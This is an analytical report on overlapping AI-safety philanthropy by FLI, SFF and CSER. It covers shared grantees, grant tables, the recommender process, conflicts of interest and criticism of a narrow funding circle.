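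FLI was willing to pay companies for this kind of work, however. Its 2024 return lists $1,452,708 to a French firm, Mithril Security, for research and development on "compute security", more than FLI contributed to the FlexHEG round. FLI recorded this as payment to a contractor, which is consistent with it reserving grants for nonprofits and hiring companies under contract.

The return doesn't list any of the four US universities among FLI's grantees that year. FLI may have paid them in 2025, or from a donor-advised fund, as it probably did with its 2023 grants. The $1 million is therefore only the amount recommended, and there is no public record that it was paid.

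## Shared grantees and the division of funding work by 2026

FLI lists 16 grants to outside groups in 2023, and SFF has at some point recommended money for 15 of those groups. Most of the 2023 grants came from a round that FLI and SFF were both funding, so the overlap is not good evidence that they chose the groups independently.

The largest cases are FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute reported giving $1,858,000 to FAR AI and $1,401,000 to the Alignment Research Center. SFF's grant table lists larger grants to both from its round for the first half of 2023, with Tallinn as the only funder. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists FLI as a Funder of that round too.

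The amounts show which grants were FLI's share of the SFF round. FLI's $1,858,000 grant to FAR AI is exactly the $2,028,000 SFF recommended minus the $170,000 FAR AI had already received as an early Speculation Grant. The same subtraction gives FLI's $481,000 for BERI's work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. FLI's grants to the research lab Ought, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and the Center for AI Safety equal SFF's recommendations. With FLI's smaller shares of the grants to the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, the seven grants total exactly $5,000,000. That is almost certainly the budget FLI brought to the round, about a quarter of the $20.5 million SFF recommended. FAR AI and the Alignment Research Center therefore shouldn't be counted as organizations that FLI and SFF chose independently.

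FLI gave another $1.5 million through SFF's second round of 2023. It seems to have made the remaining five grants, worth $2.04 million, by itself. That is within the roughly $2.7 million that FLI's accounts show was left for outside recipients that year, so FLI probably paid its share of the SFF rounds from money it had set aside at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

### Organizations with both kinds of funding

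The comparison below matches institutional grants on FLI's lists for 2022 to 2025, including its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) and *2025 Grants*, against SFF's grant table up to the 2026 Main Round. It excludes grants FLI made through SFF rounds. Nine organizations besides CSER appear in both sets of grants. A year listed without an amount means only that FLI made a grant that year.

| Organization | Work | FLI, outside SFF rounds | Recommended by SFF |
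|---|---|---|---|
| AI Objectives Institute | AI and collective decisions | $500,000 (2023) | $485,000 (2021), $492,000 (2023), $538,000 (2024), $312,000 (2026) |
| Center for Humane Technology | Social effects of technology | $500,000 (2023) | $468,000 (2025) |
| Foresight Institute | Long-term technologies | 2022, $290,000 (2023), 2025 | $80,000 (2022), $51,000 (2024), $175,000 (2025), $1,113,000 (2026) |
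| Collective Intelligence Project | Public input into AI | $150,000 (2023) | $300,000 (2023), $1,000,000 (2024) |
| Encode | Youth campaigning on AI | $250,000 (2024) | $50,000 (2024), $516,000 (2025) |
| Tarbell | AI journalism | $150,000 (2024) | $520,000 (2024), $783,000 (2025), $807,000 (2026) |
| HITRECORD | Film and online media | 2025 | $1,200,000 (2024) |
| Talos | Careers in European AI policy | 2025 | $123,000 (2024) |
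| Institute for Family Studies | Marriage and family research | 2025 | $295,000 (2026) |

The SFF column includes matching pledges, which pay out only if the organization raises money elsewhere. It also includes grants from SFF's Initiative Committee, which recommends gifts from Tallinn outside the regular rounds.

FLI paid for a particular project or programme at eight of the nine shared grantees and gave general support only to Encode, while SFF's grants to the same nine are nearly all general support. In 2024, for example, FLI's $150,000 for Tarbell went to a scheme that pays established journalists to report on harms from AI, while SFF recommended $520,000 in general support for Tarbell's fellowship. SFF's recommendations are also larger, totalling $7.7 million for the six organizations with known FLI amounts, compared with $1.84 million from FLI.

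The University of California, Berkeley is not among the nine shared grantees because the FLI and SFF money supports different work there. FLI gave $600,000 in 2023 to an AI policy training programme at the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, while SFF has recommended $720,000 over three rounds for BERI's collaboration with that centre.

Nine is a minimum, because FLI's lists are selections that leave out most winners of its open calls for proposals, many of them university researchers whom SFF may also have funded. The count also leaves out Tallinn's direct gifts. SFF's table lists about $39 million from him for 2024, but he reports funding $51 million of grants that year. Payment dates may explain some of the $12 million difference, but part of it probably went to organizations he chose without SFF.

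### Grants to people close to FLI and CSER

SFF stopped recommending grants to CSER by name in 2021, but money continued to reach people connected with the centre. SFF has also supported two recipients with ties to FLI's leaders.

| Recipient | Recommended | Round | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger's research group, Cambridge | $1,000,000 | 2021-H1 | In the engineering department, not CSER |
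| Max Tegmark's research group, MIT | $223,000 | 2023-H2 | Tegmark is FLI's president |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | $280,000 | 2024 | Joint programme of CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
| History Lab, Columbia University | $27,000 | 2024 | Led by Matthew Connelly, whom CSER had recruited as director |
| Haydn Belfield | $16,000 | Initiative Committee, 2024 | Worked at CSER for several years |
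| Windfall Trust | $16,000 | 2026 | FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on its board |

Krueger's grant is by far the largest with a Cambridge address, but it paid for a machine-learning group in another department, so it is weak evidence of support for CSER. The grant to the Cambridge programme is the strongest evidence, since CSER helps run the programme. History Lab is a Columbia project that uses computers to study government archives, and nothing suggests that its $27,000 paid for work at CSER. Belfield's grant topped up a scholarship for studying the international governance of dangerous technologies.

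The three 2024 grants with CSER connections total $323,000, more than all the grants SFF recommended for CSER under its own name combined. All the money came from Tallinn, so he was still funding people around the centre he co-founded, although only the $280,000 clearly supported the centre's work.

The figure for Tegmark's group in SFF's table is too low. SFF explains that Tallinn's own $1 million gift replaced the $223,000 instead of adding to it. The Windfall Trust grant is much smaller, and Aguirre's seat on the board doesn't show that he or FLI had any part in the grant.

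### Who does what

SFF mainly gives organizations general support, the purpose of almost every grant in its 2025 and 2026 lists. It holds a large round each year. Tallinn was the only Funder in 2025, when SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, under which the Funder adds a set amount, such as 50 cents or three dollars, for every dollar the organization raises elsewhere, up to a limit. Applicants who agreed to receive their money this way got a boost in the S-Process, because the software also counted the good that the outside money would do.

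In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a Funder. SFF had planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million in that year's Main Round and now expects to distribute $63.64 million. The individual grants add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. But $9.0 million of Tallinn's money is in matching pledges, so Moskovitz is giving more money that doesn't depend on matching.

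Besides general support, SFF's sister company is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI labs check one another's security before releasing models. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million.

FLI makes grants as well, but it spends heavily on its own campaigns. The Future of Life Institute recorded expenses of $46.2 million in its audited accounts for 2025:

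| FLI spending in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | $26.7 million |
| Its own programmes | $17.6 million |
| Management and general costs | $1.9 million |

FLI's grants had been only $7.3 million in 2024. The accounts don't list the recipients, and FLI has sent large sums to its sister organizations before, so some of the $26.7 million may not have gone to outside groups. FLI also spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than it paid its entire staff.

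FLI often chooses a subject and then looks for people to work on it. In 2024 it asked for research on how AI might affect the United Nations' development goals, received more than 100 proposals and gave ten applicants $15,000 each. It also chose six proposals for institutions that could govern advanced AI, including a "CERN for AI" modelled on Europe's shared physics laboratory. Its Vitalik Buterin fellowships pay for doctoral and postdoctoral research on AI safety, and four new fellows joined that year. In *New $4 million grants program!*, FLI announced a larger call, for projects on how AI could concentrate power.

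FLI's campaigns are separate from these grants. In 2024 it argued for California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and worked for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also published an index in which independent experts graded six AI companies on safety. Neither SFF nor CSER does advocacy on this scale.

CSER mainly receives money, which it uses for research, meetings and advice to governments. In 2022 it produced 24 publications and hosted about a dozen academic visitors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants*. Since 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Leverhulme Centre and a third centre that works on human-inspired AI. FLI's money for Connelly's post should last until mid-2028, but it is uncertain whether he still held the post at the end of 2026. CSER's present mix of funders is also uncertain.

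This division of work is an inference from what the three organizations do, since no known agreement among them sets it out. The closest thing to a written rule comes from the second SFF round of 2023, for which Tallinn and FLI each published their own funding priorities. SFF expected most or all grants to companies in that round to come from Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023). Tallinn and FLI divided the next year's round on AI chips in a way that fits this expectation, which strengthens the case that legal convenience is the reason. But the announcement covered only one round, and SFF's table lists no FLI money after 2024.

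### Is the circle too small?

Researchers inside the field have sharply criticised this way of funding research. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, argued that the study of existential risk relied on an unrepresentative moral outlook and needed more diverse people and methods. In a post published with the paper, Cremer also called for breaking up the big funding bodies and relying less on technology billionaires. She was criticising the effective altruism movement as a whole, but her criticism also applies to SFF, where one or two billionaires supply the money and people from the same community evaluate the applications.

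SFF's defenders can answer that Tallinn leaves much of the judgment to Recommenders. The 2025 round had twelve, three of them anonymous. Six served on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track and three on a Freedom Track, and they clearly disagreed. The Freedom Track accounted for $504,000 of the $516,000 recommended for Encode, while the Main Track accounted for all $754,000 recommended for the biosecurity group SecureBio. A single adviser would probably have produced a narrower list.

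The twelve Recommenders directed unequal shares of the money. SFF had planned for the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but its three members ended up recommending $13.99 million, or 41% of the total. The three on the Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million. Part of the difference arose because Recommenders could support applications from any track, but Tallinn also decided how far to defer to each of them. SFF tried to reduce the imbalance with a simulated Recommender that gave everyone's views equal weight. It accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

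The same people also turn up as evaluators and as recipients:

- Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, served on the Freedom Track a year after SFF's table records a $200,000 unconditional gift to him from Tallinn.
- Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, served on the Main Track in the round that recommended $1.6 million for their institute. Nearly all of that came from the Freedom Track, as one would expect if the two stayed out of the decision.
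- Daniel Kokotajlo was a Recommender in early 2023 and went on to found the AI Futures Project, for which SFF has since recommended $3.8 million.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, was on the Main Track in 2025. SFF had funded the Cambridge programme he directs a year earlier, but it recommended nothing for the programme in his own round.

This is common in a small specialist field, where the people who know the work best are often those doing it. It is also what the critics mean by a connected group. A conflict rule that keeps people away from their own applications can't do much about shared assumptions.

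Moskovitz's arrival is a stronger answer, since Tallinn supplied all the money in 2025 but only about 54% in the 2026 Main Round. Moskovitz is hardly an outsider, though. He is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was already one of the field's largest funders. Of the 115 grants in SFF's table for 2026, 70 combine money from both men and 45 come from Tallinn alone, so Moskovitz funded nothing that Tallinn passed over. They chose from the same pool of applications but clearly had different preferences. Tallinn sometimes gave only a token amount, such as $19,000 beside Moskovitz's $1 million for the research group Dovetail.

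FLI's money comes from a separate source, Buterin's gift, and its choices differ from SFF's more than the shared grantees suggest. FLI's lists for 2023 to 2025 include 17 organizations that it funded outside SFF rounds, and nine of them are also SFF grantees. But those nine received only about 30% of the $6.2 million in such grants that FLI listed for 2023 and 2024. The two largest grants went to groups that aren't in SFF's table, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI ($1.85 million) and the Federation of American Scientists ($1.5 million).

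SFF and FLI are less independent in who controls them than in where their money comes from. Tallinn takes part in FLI's decisions "as one of five directors", according to FLI, and under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. In 2022 he was also a director of Lightcone Foundation, FLI's main source of money. The other directors can outvote him in both places, which limits his influence, but a group that fails to persuade him at SFF will find him among the decision-makers at FLI too.

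SFF has tried to bring in donors from outside this circle. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists, for other donors, grants that the Recommenders would have made with more money than Tallinn provided. The matching pledges have the same purpose, and SFF's stated goals for them include "diversifying the funding landscape". They will do that only if the matching money comes from new donors, because a grantee that claimed its pledge with money from Moskovitz or FLI would depend just as much on the same few people.
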